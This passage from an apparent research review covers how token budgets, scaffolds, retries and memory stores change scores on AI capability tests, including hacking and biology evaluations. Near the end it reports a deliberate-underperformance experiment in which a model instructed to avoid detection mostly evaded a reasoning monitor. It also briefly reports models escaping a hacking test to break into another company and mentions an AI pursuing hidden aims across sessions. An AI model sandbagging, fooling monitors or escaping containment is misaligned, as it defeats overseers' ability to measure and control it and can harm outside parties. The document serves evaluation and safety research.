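METR's comparison supports the sceptics on software tasks, which companies train for intensively. It is much less informative about work that is harder to grade automatically, such as running a business or operating a computer through its screen, where developers have probably spent less effort on both training and scaffolds. ClawsBench shows that spring 2026 models could still score near zero because they lacked a few pages of instructions.

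The ARC-AGI-3 scores give some support to each side. On the standard set-up, replacing GPT-5.6 with GPT-6 added about 55 percentage points in less than two months, more than the 36 points that the adapted software added to GPT-6 at the highest reasoning setting. But replacing GPT-6 with GPT-6.2 added only about 8 points on the standard set-up, far less than the adapted software added to either model.

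## What larger compute budgets reveal

A model with good tools and a suitable scaffold can still fail because the evaluator stops it too early. In 2026, UK AISI gave models far larger token budgets than evaluators normally allow. The extra tokens raised average scores by about 12 percentage points on hard mathematics and on expert exam questions, but hardly at all on medical conversations. On hacking tests, models solved some tasks only after using more than 10 million tokens.

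### Seven benchmarks with higher limits

The broadest evidence comes from McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. They tested six models, three successive releases each from Anthropic and OpenAI, on five benchmarks. The models could run programs in three of these: TerminalBench (command-line work), SWE-Bench Pro (changes to real software projects) and FrontierMath (advanced mathematics). They had no tools for Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), which contains expert questions from many subjects, or for HealthBench, which presents medical conversations. The team also reused AISI's earlier results on two hacking benchmarks, bringing the total to 12 models, though only two of them took all seven tests.

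Every model in the main experiment used the same simple ReAct scaffold, with three changes from normal practice:

- Each attempt had a budget of 5 to 30 million tokens, counting everything the model read, wrote and reasoned. (The hacking tests allowed 50 or 100 million.)
- When the running text passed 130,000 tokens, the model summarised the earlier part, so that it could keep working beyond its context window.
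- The model could submit up to 999 answers per attempt instead of one. If it kept submitting the same answer, the software ended the attempt.

Each model made ten attempts at every task. In five of them, the software acknowledged each answer without revealing whether it was correct. In the other five, the software reported whether each answer was correct, and the attempt ended at the first correct one.

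### From a score to a curve

McFadyen and colleagues record how many tokens each attempt had used when it first reached its best score. On a pass/fail test, this gives a simple curve:

S(t) = attempts solved within t tokens ÷ all attempts

Suppose a model makes five attempts at a task. It solves the task after 0.4 million tokens in one attempt, 3 million in another and 8 million in a third, and it never succeeds in the other two. Then the success rate S is 20% at 1 million tokens, 40% at 5 million and 60% at 10 million. An evaluator who stopped every attempt at 1 million would have reported 20%.

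The curve of score against token cap can't fall, because an attempt that has produced a correct answer still counts as correct at any larger cap. The score at any cap is therefore a lower bound on the score at a larger one. If the curve is still rising at the cap, a larger cap would probably give a meaningfully higher score, since some of the unfinished attempts would have succeeded with more tokens. A flat curve is harder to interpret, because the model may have reached its limit or may need a better scaffold to use the extra tokens.

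To check whether a curve is still rising, McFadyen and colleagues look at the last doubling of the budget:

growth at the cap = (score at the cap − score at half the cap) ÷ log₁₀ 2

Growth at the cap is in percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens. If a model scores 60% at 5 million tokens and 63% at 10 million, its growth at the cap is 3 ÷ 0.301 (the base-10 logarithm of 2), or about 10 points. The paper calls growth weak if it is below 1 point, meaning the last doubling added less than 0.3 points.

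These curves may exaggerate the gain from a larger budget, because the small-budget results come from partway through long runs. METR (2026) points out that a model actually run with a small budget might work differently, just as someone who expects to work for a day plans differently from someone who expects to work for a week. A model that knew it had only 1 million tokens might have submitted an answer sooner. METR considers it unclear how much this matters in practice.

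### Gains beyond the usual budgets

The table shows the models' average gain when the budget rises from the upper end of what other evaluators typically use to the largest in the study. The last column divides each gain by log₁₀ of the ratio between the two budgets to put the gains on a common scale.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (upper end) | Largest budget | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
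|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLE | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The two large gains varied so much (±11.0 points for FrontierMath and ±10.4 for HLE) that the averages are a poor guide to what any one model would gain. FrontierMath also had only 12 tasks, so its gain amounts to 1.4 tasks. The newer models may have seen some of those tasks in training. The starting points for HLE and HealthBench are approximate because the published limits count only the model's output, while the study counts all tokens.

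TerminalBench's small gain is misleading for a different reason. The budget grew by only 37%, and over that range the score rose almost as steeply as FrontierMath's. All six models were still improving at the cap. On HealthBench, all six had levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens, and a budget 600 times as large made almost no difference.

AISI's *More compute, more capability*, from July 2026, gives a much larger figure for software. Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro by about 25%. This does not contradict the gains of 1.3 and 0.3 points, because those start from 7.3 and 16 million tokens, after most of the improvement has already happened. (It is unclear whether the 25% is in percentage points. The models finished at about two-thirds of the tasks on each benchmark, so a proportional rise of 25% would be about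 13 points.)

For TerminalBench, the lower starting point is probably closer to normal practice. The benchmark limits each task to between 10 minutes and 3.3 hours. The models used 7.3 million tokens in 3.3 hours, but the median limit is only 15 minutes, so most tasks stop far earlier. On SWE-Bench Pro, published tests allow 50 to 250 turns, or about 0.5 to 16 million tokens. Readers often can't tell which limit applied to a published score. McFadyen and colleagues checked 61 sources, and 42 gave no token limit.

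### Several answers instead of one

Part of the improvement came from letting the models answer more than once. This table gives the rise in success from the first submitted answer to the best level reached:

| Benchmark | Gain without feedback | Gain with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 5.3 | 7.5 |
| TerminalBench | 8.4 | 12.4 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 12.7 | 16.0 |
| HealthBench | 12.7 | 15.7 |
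| HLE | 9.3 | 25.2 |

Feedback reliably raised eventual success only on HLE and SWE-Bench Pro. On HLE, it seems to have helped mainly by keeping the models searching. Without it, they usually settled on an answer and repeated it until the software ended the attempt. With it, they knew that they had to try something else. (The team had removed the multiple-choice questions, so the models could not simply work through the options.)

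On FrontierMath and HealthBench, the models made 90% of the gain within three answers, while they needed 12 or 13 on HLE. On TerminalBench, feedback cut the number from 14 to five, perhaps because each attempt is long and it helps to know early that an approach has failed. Three short answers use few tokens, which explains how HealthBench could benefit from repeated answers but not from a large budget.

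How far these gains carry over to ordinary use depends on whether anyone can recognise the right answer. A hacker can see whether an attack got into the system, and a programmer can run the code, but a patient with three different pieces of medical advice usually can't tell which is right. Even the scores without feedback count an attempt as solved if any of its answers was right, including one that the model later abandoned. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or the last answer, success fell on most benchmarks, though not on SWE-Bench Pro. It fell furthest on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then made it worse. A small trial suggested that another model could recover much of the loss on some benchmarks by picking the best answer.

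An evaluator can also divide the same number of tokens among several independent attempts. Splitting the full budget ten ways and counting a task as solved if any attempt succeeded raised the score on HLE from 42% to 61% and on HealthBench from 50% to 78%. Scores rose only 3 points on FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro, and 6 points on TerminalBench. Tasks on these three benchmarks need long, connected work, so a tenth of the budget may not be enough to finish them. The newest models gained least from the split, and three of them did worse on FrontierMath.

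*When Agents Slow Down* (2026) tested four agent systems with budgets from 100,000 to 100 million tokens and found that very long runs eventually lose their advantage over fresh, independent attempts. It rates solutions on the Elo scale used in chess, where a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. Independent attempts gain exactly 400 points for every tenfold increase in budget if someone picks the best result, because a group with ten times as many attempts as another is ten times as likely to contain the best one. All four systems kept improving up to 100 million tokens, but at the largest budgets each was gaining less than 400 points per tenfold increase.

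### Hacking tests at 50 million tokens

AISI first reported the effect for hacking in March 2026, in *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study with the security company Irregular. The models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens per attempt. Irregular allowed up to 1,000 turns on its own tasks and also found that success kept rising.

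On AISI's tasks, each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points. The institute gives a hypothetical example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and 30% of the time at 50 million. The budget has grown 25-fold, which is log₂ 25 ≈ 4.6 doublings, so each doubling is worth 25 ÷ 4.6, or about 5.4 points:

| Tokens | 2 million | 4 million | 8 million | 16 million | 32 million | 50 million |
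|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 5% | 10.4% | 15.8% | 21.1% | 26.5% | 30% |

Suppose a developer treats 20% as the danger threshold. An evaluator who stops at 10 million tokens gets 17.5% and reports that the model is below the threshold, but the model would cross it at about 14 million. The same table shows why evaluators stop early. Going from 2 to 4 million tokens adds 5.4 points, while the same gain later requires going from 25 to 50 million.

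A single run is still cheap. At the 50-million-token limit, AISI paid about $10 per run on average and never as much as $60. Irregular paid from under $1 for easy tasks to nearly $100 for a few of the hardest. Repetition adds to the expense. At AISI's average, five attempts at each of 71 tasks would cost about $3,550 per model. That is a small sum for a government, but AISI's *Optimal stopping* reports that some tests now need hundreds of millions of tokens. The post introduces software that stops repeating a test once the estimate is precise enough. In trials it saved 57% to 97% of the planned runs, but these were on public benchmarks such as mathematics questions and writing tasks, not long hacking runs.

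Irregular suggests choosing a budget by the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This cost is high when the budget is very small, because almost nothing succeeds. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again once the extra tokens mostly prolong runs that have already gone wrong. The budget with the lowest cost per success is a sensible choice for someone who wants value for money, but less clearly so for testing whether a model is dangerous, because an attacker may be willing to pay much more for one success.

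Lecture slides from Stanford CS224R (2026), a course on reinforcement learning, contrast typical safety tests, which cost less than $100, with a hostile state that could easily spend $10 million, a difference of about 17 doublings. AISI's trend cannot continue across that whole range, because 17 doublings at 5.4 points each would add more than 90 points to a score of 30%, taking it past 100%. The gain per doubling must shrink at some point, and the slowdown in *When Agents Slow Down* suggests that this may happen well before spending reaches $10 million.

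### Longer tasks and a steeper trend

A fixed token budget lowers scores most on the longest tasks. In its July post, AISI compared the fewest tokens used in a successful run on each of 211 software tasks and 78 hacking tasks with the time a skilled person would need. The two rose together as a power law with an exponent of roughly 0.7 to 1.0. If tokens grow as human time to that power, a task that takes a person twice as long needs between 1.6 and 2 times as many tokens. AISI roughly estimates that a task that takes a person an hour needs millions of tokens, and one that takes a week needs billions.

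Estimates of a model's time horizon depend on the token budget. On AISI's hacking tasks, the estimated frontier horizon at an 80% success rate rises from about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours with 50 million. One recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours.

The direction of this change is much more certain than the figure of 14 hours. In May, AISI's longest hacking task took an expert 12 hours, so a 14-hour horizon is an extrapolation unless the institute has since added longer tasks. AISI also wrote in May that it could not calculate horizons without the 2.5-million cap because success rates were too high. Not every long task needs a large budget, since Mythos Preview had solved the six longest under that cap.

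The budget also affects how fast AI seems to be improving. For models released in the year before the July post, the frontier trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. If horizons doubled every four months at the small budget, for example, they would double every two and a half months at the large one. So although AISI keeps a fixed budget to compare models over time, the scores may not show the right rate of progress.

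The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company's network, is the clearest case of a task that needs a large budget. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes 32 steps, from scouting the network to taking it over, which would take a person an estimated 20 hours. No model has finished with a budget below 30 million tokens. With 100 million, Mythos Preview became the first to finish, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

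In April, AISI expected Mythos Preview to keep improving beyond 100 million tokens. A newer version finished in six of ten attempts, and McFadyen and colleagues found that its performance levelled off before the cap. The oldest model they tested on The Last Ones, Sonnet 4.5, also levelled off, but probably because it was stuck. Extra budget seems to matter most for models that can make progress but are not yet close to the top score.

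The simulated network had no defenders, and the models faced no penalty for setting off alarms. In a real attack, someone may notice the intruder before it uses 100 million tokens.

### Why newer models gain more

Until late 2025, larger budgets rarely changed results on hacking tests much. According to AISI's March post, many older models soon lost track of what they had done, failed to recover from mistakes or could not plan far ahead. Newer models can keep making progress, so the same increase in tokens helps them more.

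McFadyen and colleagues separated the improvement between model generations into three parts. Reach is the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two attempts, so a single lucky success doesn't count. Reliability is how often it solves the tasks within its reach, and efficiency is how many tokens it needs to solve them. They left out The Last Ones because it is a single task. Reach improved on all six remaining benchmarks, and reliability improved on all but HealthBench. From the oldest model to the newest, the chance that a hacking task of average difficulty was within reach rose by about 49 percentage points.

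Newer models used tokens more efficiently on only four of the six benchmarks, with no clear improvement on FrontierMath and HLE. The improvement was largest on the hacking tasks, where the newest model used about a quarter as many output tokens as the oldest on tasks it could solve. A small budget can still miss more of a newer model's ability, because newer models can also solve harder tasks, which tend to need more tokens. If they had only become more efficient, a small budget would have captured more of their ability with each release.

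AISI's July post says that newer models generally benefit disproportionately from extra compute. The paper supports this for only some tests. On the hacking tasks, the gain from each tenfold increase in tokens, counted from the point where a model began to succeed, had a rank correlation of 0.94 with release date, where 1 would mean a perfect match in order. The correlation was 0.60 on FrontierMath and TerminalBench, and close to zero on HLE and HealthBench. On SWE-Bench Pro it was 0.20, which means little with six models.

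*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), also conflicts with the stronger version of the claim. It reports that performance levelled off in every release period and that the gain per token showed no consistent trend. However, the largest budget that models could still use productively grew over time. Both analyses therefore support testing newer models with more tokens, although they differ on whether each extra token has become more valuable.

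### Why checkable tasks gain most

Extra tokens help when a model can detect and correct its mistakes. For example, an agent that writes a program can run it, see the error and try again. AISI thinks this is why gains appear strongest in code, hacking and mathematics, and weaker where feedback is missing, late or unreliable. HealthBench fits this explanation, since the models had no tools and could not learn from the conversation that their advice was poor.

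Checkability doesn't explain every result. SWE-Bench Pro lets models run code, yet scores barely changed beyond 16 million tokens, and most failed attempts ended with the model repeating itself. Quadrupling the budget also changed little in METR's experiment with Claude Code. On HLE, models had no tools, but their scores rose by almost 12 points. Part of that gain came from the experimenters telling the models whether they were right, but success also rose by 8 points without feedback. A model can apparently improve by reconsidering a hard question without any outside check, at least when only one of its several answers has to be correct.

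### What the design cannot separate

All of these results come from models working in particular scaffolds, the software around the model. AISI acknowledges in its March post that it can't say exactly how much of the hacking gain comes from the model and how much from the scaffold. The model clearly matters, because models with the same type of scaffold differed in how well they used large budgets. But the scaffold also has to let an agent continue past its context window, and a better design might bring out more ability at every budget.

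McFadyen and colleagues face the same problem with their flat curves. They tested only one simple scaffold, without more elaborate searches or tools designed for each benchmark. Their experiment can't show whether HealthBench scores stayed flat because the models lacked medical knowledge, because the scaffold suited the task badly, or because the grading could no longer distinguish good answers from better ones. Another model graded the answers, and its scores were noisy but not biased in either direction.

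In *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, the AI researcher Brown proposes that developers report how performance changes with compute in their safety frameworks, instead of a single number. METR's advice is less sweeping. One score is enough for most purposes if performance levels off at a modest budget, as it did on HealthBench in this scaffold. If performance is still rising, as it was for all ten models on AISI's hacking tasks at 50 million tokens, the evaluator also needs to report how steeply it is rising.

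## Memory stores for AI agents

A larger token budget helps an agent only within a single attempt. Each new session starts with an empty context window, so the agent loses whatever it learned unless the scaffold saved it in a memory store. In one set of simulated household tasks, a store of past attempts raised an agent's score from 39 out of 50 to between 47 and 49. On harder work that runs over several sessions, stores have improved results on some kinds of task and worsened them on others.

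In *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of 1,547 papers, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) warn that researchers often confuse long-term memory with the length of the context window, which is a property of the model, and with the number of steps a job requires, which is a property of the task. Long-term memory is a property of the whole system and means that information from one session is still available in a later one, so a model with a huge context window has none if every session starts blank. An agent with a small window can still finish a long task if its scaffold keeps summarising earlier work, as AISI's scaffold did in the budget tests.

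### How a memory store works

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *WorldMemArena*, divide the process into four steps: writing, maintaining, retrieving and using. Suppose an agent organises a conference over three sessions, each of which begins with an empty context window:

1. **Writing.** In the first session, the venue tells the agent that the hall holds 120 people and has a new carpet. The agent records the capacity and ignores the carpet.
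2. **Maintaining.** In the second session, the venue moves the event to a room for 80. The agent replaces the old figure. If it only added the new one, the store would contain both.
3. **Retrieving.** In the third session, the organiser asks the agent to open registration. The agent searches the store for limits on attendance, and the scaffold copies the matching note into the context window.
4. **Using.** The agent closes registration at 80 people. It could still fail at this point by reading the note and then setting no limit.

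The simplest store is a raw log, which keeps everything word for word but soon becomes too long to read in full. Summaries are shorter, but each round of summarising can drop a detail. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026) gives the example of an instruction never to call a company's live database. The instruction may survive the first summary but be gone by the third, because it came up only once.

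Software can search either kind of store by similarity. It turns each entry into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, does the same with the query, and returns the entries whose numbers are closest to the query's. Keyword search looks for shared words instead. Both methods depend on a good query. If a user asks "Why did that crash?", the answer may be in an error log from two sessions ago that doesn't resemble the question.

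Linked notes also record how entries relate. *Big Enough to Break Out* (Lovelace, Berryman and colleagues, 2026) describes one such design, Andrej Karpathy's LLM Wiki. The model reads each source once, adds what it learns to a set of linked pages, and later answers from those pages.

None of these designs changes the model. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) compares a store to a shopping list, which turns recall into the easier task of recognition without enlarging anyone's memory.

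### MemoryArena

*Benchmarking Agent Memory in Interdependent Multi-Session Agentic Tasks* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), presented at ICML, introduces MemoryArena, a test of 701 tasks with an average of about seven parts each. Every part has its own session, and later parts depend on earlier ones. In the 150 shopping tasks, the agent buys six products that have to work together. In the 270 travel tasks, it plans a trip for a group whose members join one at a time and refer to one another's bookings. The 221 web searches add one condition per session, and the 60 mathematics and physics problems follow derivations from research papers.

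He and colleagues compared three ways of carrying information forward. A long-context agent receives the full history of the earlier sessions in its prompt. A retrieval system stores the history and returns the parts that seem relevant. A dedicated memory system condenses the history into notes and manages them. These are the shares of whole tasks that GPT-5-mini solved with each, averaged over four retrieval systems and five memory systems:

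| Task | Full history | Retrieval systems | Memory systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Group travel | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Web search | 6% | 19% | 15% |
| Mathematics | 21% | 23% | 16% |
| Physics | 50% | 48% | 33% |
| Average of the five | 16% | 18% | 13% |

The average in the last row gives 20 physics problems the same weight as 270 trips. If every task counts equally, agents given the full history solve about 5% of tasks, those with memory systems 7% and those with retrieval systems 9%. Whether a dedicated memory system beats the full history therefore depends on the weighting.

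The stores clearly helped only with web search, where a single session can produce more than 120,000 tokens and the full history becomes too long for the model to use well. A stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, showed the same pattern. Its web search score rose from 6% with the full history to 35% with the best retrieval system, but its shopping score fell from 13% to 4% or less. He and colleagues suggest that stores return information in fragments or out of order, and that the models had not been trained to query them.

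In MemoryArena's published results, long-context agents did about as well as memory systems, and the best average in the main comparison was 20%. These results do not support the claim in Du's survey that replacing an active memory system with a long-context agent cut task completion from over 80% to roughly 45%.

MemoryArena also provides little evidence of how much an agent loses without memory, because even its simplest agents can see everything that happened before. An agent that started each session with no record of earlier ones would have to guess what it had already bought.

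The scores near zero partly reflect strict grading. With the full history, GPT-5-mini made 58% of the purchases correctly. If its mistakes were independent, it would get all six right only 4% of the time (0.58⁶ ≈ 0.04). Poor reasoning also seems to be a large part of the problem. On the travel tasks, a long-context agent had all the information it needed in its prompt. It met 48% of the requirements that depended on nothing earlier, but only 15% of those at the end of the longest chains of dependent requirements.

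He and colleagues then approximated a perfect memory by giving the agent the correct results of all earlier parts, with short notes on how to reach them. Success rose by 16 percentage points in mathematics, 5 in travel and web search, and less than 2 in shopping. Most tasks remained unsolved, so a better store alone would not have been enough to solve them.

### Learning from earlier tasks

An agent can also use a store to learn from tasks not directly connected to the current one. *Selective Memory Retention for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Reddy, 2026) tested this on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household jobs. An agent running GPT-5-mini attempted 100 tasks and stored a summary of each attempt, including whether it had succeeded. It then attempted 50 new tasks of the same kinds, and the scaffold retrieved up to five of the most similar summaries for each one.

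Without memory, the agent solved 39 of the 50 tasks. With memory, it solved 47 to 49, depending on the rule for discarding old entries. It also took 10 to 12 steps on average instead of 21. A test without the store would have understated this agent's success rate by 16 to 20 percentage points. Using the store resembles practice more than note-taking, because the agent could have solved the new tasks without any record of the old ones.

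Reddy also studied interference, in which similar entries compete and the wrong ones are retrieved, a problem similar to cue overload in human memory. After each real entry, Reddy added three false ones that described failed attempts at the same task. The share of retrieved entries that were relevant fell from 20% to 12%. When the store kept only the 50 newest entries, the share fell from 16% to 4%. Search by similarity could not filter out the false entries because they described the same task as the real ones.

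A rule that took account of whether each attempt had succeeded kept the share at about 17%. The experiment favoured that rule, since all the false entries were failed attempts. Worse retrieval did little damage to the agent's work. The agent solved 94 to 97 of 100 tasks with the polluted stores and 88 without memory. These are single runs on one fairly easy benchmark, so misleading entries could do more harm on tasks the model is less able to do unaided.

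The idea of storing experience goes back at least to Voyager, a 2023 agent that played Minecraft. It saved each working routine as a small program with a description, and combined programs from this skill library to handle new tasks. A table in Du's survey gives 15.3 as Voyager's advantage over earlier Minecraft agents. Du also writes that Voyager reached milestones 15.3 times more slowly without the skill library, but the table's figure compares Voyager with other agents, so it does not measure what the library added.

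### Where memory fails

WorldMemArena lets researchers see which step went wrong. Its 461 tasks combine text and images and run over 18 sessions on average. Liu and colleagues marked in advance which facts an agent should record, when those facts change, and which ones each question requires. They then tested ten retrieval and memory systems with the same model, GPT-5.4-nano.

Across the ten systems, the share of correct answers was more closely related to the share of the required evidence that a system retrieved (rank correlation 0.93) than to the share of important facts it recorded (0.22). For example, a system called M2A recorded 87% of the important facts and answered 50% of the questions correctly, while A-Mem, which uses linked notes, recorded only 53% of the facts but answered 55% correctly. Ten systems are a small sample, but the difference between the two correlations is large.

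The systems also handled only 53% to 59% of updates correctly, and most tended to add the new fact without removing the old one.

When the whole history fits in the context window, a memory store can make results worse. DeepSeek V4 answered 69% of the questions when its prompt contained all the sessions, but 50% when it worked in OpenClaw and had to manage its own memory.

What a test misses by leaving memory out depends on which step would have failed.

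**The agent stores the wrong thing.** No search can recover a detail that the agent never recorded. In *Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory*, Yuan, Su and Yao (2026) combined three ways of storing memories with three ways of searching them and asked GPT-5-mini 1,540 questions about long conversations. With the best search method, the model answered 81% of questions correctly from raw pieces of conversation, 77% from extracted facts and 73% from summaries. An evaluator who tries only summaries may conclude that memory adds little, even though a user who keeps the full log would get more from the same model.

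**The search misses the right item.** In the same experiment, accuracy averaged 57% with keyword search and 77% when a second model picked the best results from combined keyword and similarity searches. Retrieval failures affected 11% to 46% of all questions, though this count includes cases where the store lacked the necessary detail. In a MemoryArena shopping task, the agent had bought a compact soundbar in the second session and needed a wall mount in the third. The rules required an articulating mount for compact models. Keyword search returned the rules but not the earlier purchase, and the agent bought the wrong mount. With the full history, the same model bought the right one. Better search software could fix this without any change to the model, so a test with a poor search can understate ability almost as much as a test with no store.

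**The agent finds the item but does not use it.** A test without memory then understates ability only a little, because the model would not have used the information anyway. Yuan and colleagues found this on only 4% to 8% of questions. It is probably more common when an agent has to act, because a long job, unlike a question, often does not point to the fact it needs. *Remember When It Matters* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that notice a requirement and later violate it while fixing something else, even when the requirement is still in the context window.

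To remedy this, Wu and colleagues added a second model that keeps notes and decides at each step whether to give the agent a reminder. On the command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0, the reminders raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's score from 37.6% to 45.9%. The score of Opus 4.6, a stronger model, rose from 43.5% to 45.9%, a gain of two tasks.

Memory may not account for most of Sonnet's gain, because the reminders came from a stronger model, Opus 4.6. In a related experiment on customer-service tasks, Sonnet scored 55.0% alone, 61.2% with the full system, and 60.8% when Wu and colleagues removed the stored notes and let Opus advise from recent events alone. Opus's advice seems to have produced nearly all of that improvement, although the notes did help on the airline tasks.

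A model's failure to use its notes may disappear in the next release, so a finding that memory adds nothing applies only to the model tested.

### Dangerous tasks that would need memory

Memory should matter most for dangerous tasks that outlast one context window or session. An intruder in a company's network may find a password on one computer and need it many steps later on another. Someone seeking help with a biological weapon over several months would want advice that took account of earlier failed experiments. An AI system pursuing a hidden aim across sessions would need some record of that aim, unless training had built it into the model. A single exam question about viruses and most short hacking exercises need no memory store.

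Direct evidence comes from penetration testing, in which security specialists attack a system with permission in order to find its weaknesses. *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (2026) reports what each part of an agent running GPT-5.2 contributed. Memory raised the agent's score on a set of hacking exercises called XBOW from 77 to 85. It also raised the number of machines compromised from 11 to 12 out of 13 on another benchmark, and from three to four on a practice network called GOAD. The fourth GOAD machine required the agent to keep login details it had found earlier. The gain on XBOW is substantial, but a difference of one machine could easily be luck.

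Lovelace and colleagues found no such benefit. They added a record of what the agent had already explored to two versions of PentestGPT, a penetration-testing agent, and tested both on three deliberately vulnerable machines. The older version ran the open model Kimi K2.5 and needed a person to type in its commands. The record nearly tripled that version's reasoning time per step without improving its results. In the failed runs that the researchers could review, the agent usually had the evidence it needed but never turned it into a specific plan of attack.

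The newer version, which ran Claude Opus 4.8 without human help, solved all three machines with or without the notes, so it had no room to improve on these targets. The researchers also found that it never lost track of earlier findings, which was the problem the notes were meant to prevent.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. The agent that benefited from memory had started with a sliding window, which drops older material as new material arrives. Both versions of PentestGPT already kept a record of their progress, so Lovelace and colleagues measured how much a second record added. A hacking test that leaves out all memory may well understate ability on a long attack, but if the test already includes a basic record, leaving out a more elaborate store may make little difference.

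Lovelace and colleagues also emptied the notes before every run, so their experiment could not measure what an attacker might gain by carrying experience from one target to the next, as Reddy's household agent did. No comparable experiment seems to exist for biology or for an AI system pursuing its own aims over several sessions. Results from shopping and household tasks are a poor basis for estimating the gap in either case.

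## Which aids current dangerous-capability tests include

Companies that test their own models for dangerous abilities now supply many of the aids that Meta left out in 2024. In one hacking test from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model spent 29 hours attacking a web browser, with debuggers, web access and up to 64 subagents (agents that take on parts of the job). The premise that tests leave out tools and scaffolds is mostly out of date for hacking. OpenAI gives less detail about the aids in its biology and AI research tests, and it seldom states a token budget in any field.

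### What the companies disclose

A system card is a company's report on how it tested a model and what safeguards it added. The Astra card covers biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that speeds up AI research. This is what its descriptions of some of the main tests say about the conditions:

| Test | Tools and scaffold | Budget | Attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology: four sets of laboratory questions | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
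| Biology: predicting which viral shells will work | Python, web search | Not stated | Not stated |
| Biology: predicting how a virus evolves | Python, sequence-analysis tools, biological AI models | Not stated | Not stated |
| Hacking: ExploitBench | Development and debugging tools | Not stated | Five, with results combined |
| Hacking: ExploitGym | Source code and build materials, no internet | Token cap of unstated size, no time limit | Not stated |
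| Hacking: browser and operating system | Codex, web access, debuggers, up to 64 subagents | No limit stated; up to 41 hours used | Not stated |
| AI research: PostTrainBench Lite | One GPU, internet, stored datasets | Five hours | Not stated |
| AI research: MLE-Bench Revised | Computing power and contest data | Not stated | Up to three scored submissions |

None of the descriptions mentions a memory store, or fine-tuning to make the model better at the dangerous task. OpenAI did run some biology tests on a "helpful-only" version of the model, which does not refuse dangerous requests. It also says that it tried different prompts and scaffolds where relevant, and that its results are only a lower bound.

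The missing details matter most where OpenAI concluded that the model fell short of a higher rating. It rated Astra's hacking ability "Critical", the highest level in its safety framework, so better aids could not have raised that rating. But it rated Astra below Critical in biology and below "High", the next level down, in AI research. A longer run or a better scaffold could in principle raise either rating.

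Two of the five AI research tests show how this could happen. In PostTrainBench Lite, an agent has to improve a small language model by training it further, and it gets five hours instead of the original test's ten. For MLE-Bench Revised, a set of machine-learning contests, OpenAI produced a range of strong solutions with software that uses extra computing power, then ranked the model's own solutions, made without that software, against them. The score is useful for comparing models, but it doesn't measure how well the model would do with the software, which OpenAI already had.

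In July, Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 on five hacking benchmarks, including ExploitBench and ExploitGym, and UK AISI tested it on simulated networks. Anthropic used at least four of the five again for the models it released in September. An agent in ExploitGym has to build a working attack and run it against a remote target, which it can't do in a single reply without tools. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a general section on elicitation and separate ones for hacking and manipulation.

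### Refusals, offline tests and deliberate failure

Refusals can hide as much of a model's ability as a missing tool can. One of OpenAI's biology tests has 60 multiple-choice questions on practical knowledge that people usually learn only in a laboratory or from other specialists. Astra scored 63%, below the company's warning threshold of 80%, but it had refused or only partly answered many questions. When OpenAI counted all of these as correct, the score rose to 90%.

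That correction probably makes the score too high, because the model may not have known every answer it withheld. SecureBio, a nonprofit that also tested Astra, instead leaves refused questions out of its scores. Applied to OpenAI's test, that method gives 63.3 ÷ (100 − 26.7), or about 86%. Both corrected scores are above the threshold, so the raw score alone would have wrongly placed the model below it.

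Refusals do not explain Astra's low scores on harder biological design. OpenAI reports scores for the ordinary and helpful-only versions on three new tests of this kind. The helpful-only version did slightly better on two and slightly worse on the third, and neither version crossed a threshold.

Security worries have also led testers to remove some aids. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a hacking test and broke into another AI company, Hugging Face. The version of ExploitGym that OpenAI used for Astra keeps the agent offline and stops it from installing software, to discourage cheating and escape. The security company Irregular also tested Astra without giving it access to the public internet. A real attacker would have the internet and any software they wanted. CSIS argues that safe tests should not perfectly reproduce real conditions, but it wants evaluators to disclose the limits.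 It is unclear how much the restrictions lower scores, partly because they also prevent some false successes.

No aid will help if a model fails on purpose. OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate mistakes. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch a model that covertly underperformed. Astra was following instructions, so the experiment is not evidence that it held back in the real tests.

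### Criticism of company reports

In 2025, critics argued that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published test results without explaining why those results meant their models were safe. They also accused the companies of poor elicitation. Their clearest example came from RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. On part of it, Anthropic reported a score of 0.21 for Claude Sonnet 3.6 and 0.24 for its successor, Sonnet 3.7. METR had already obtained 0.51 from Sonnet 3.6 on the same tasks.

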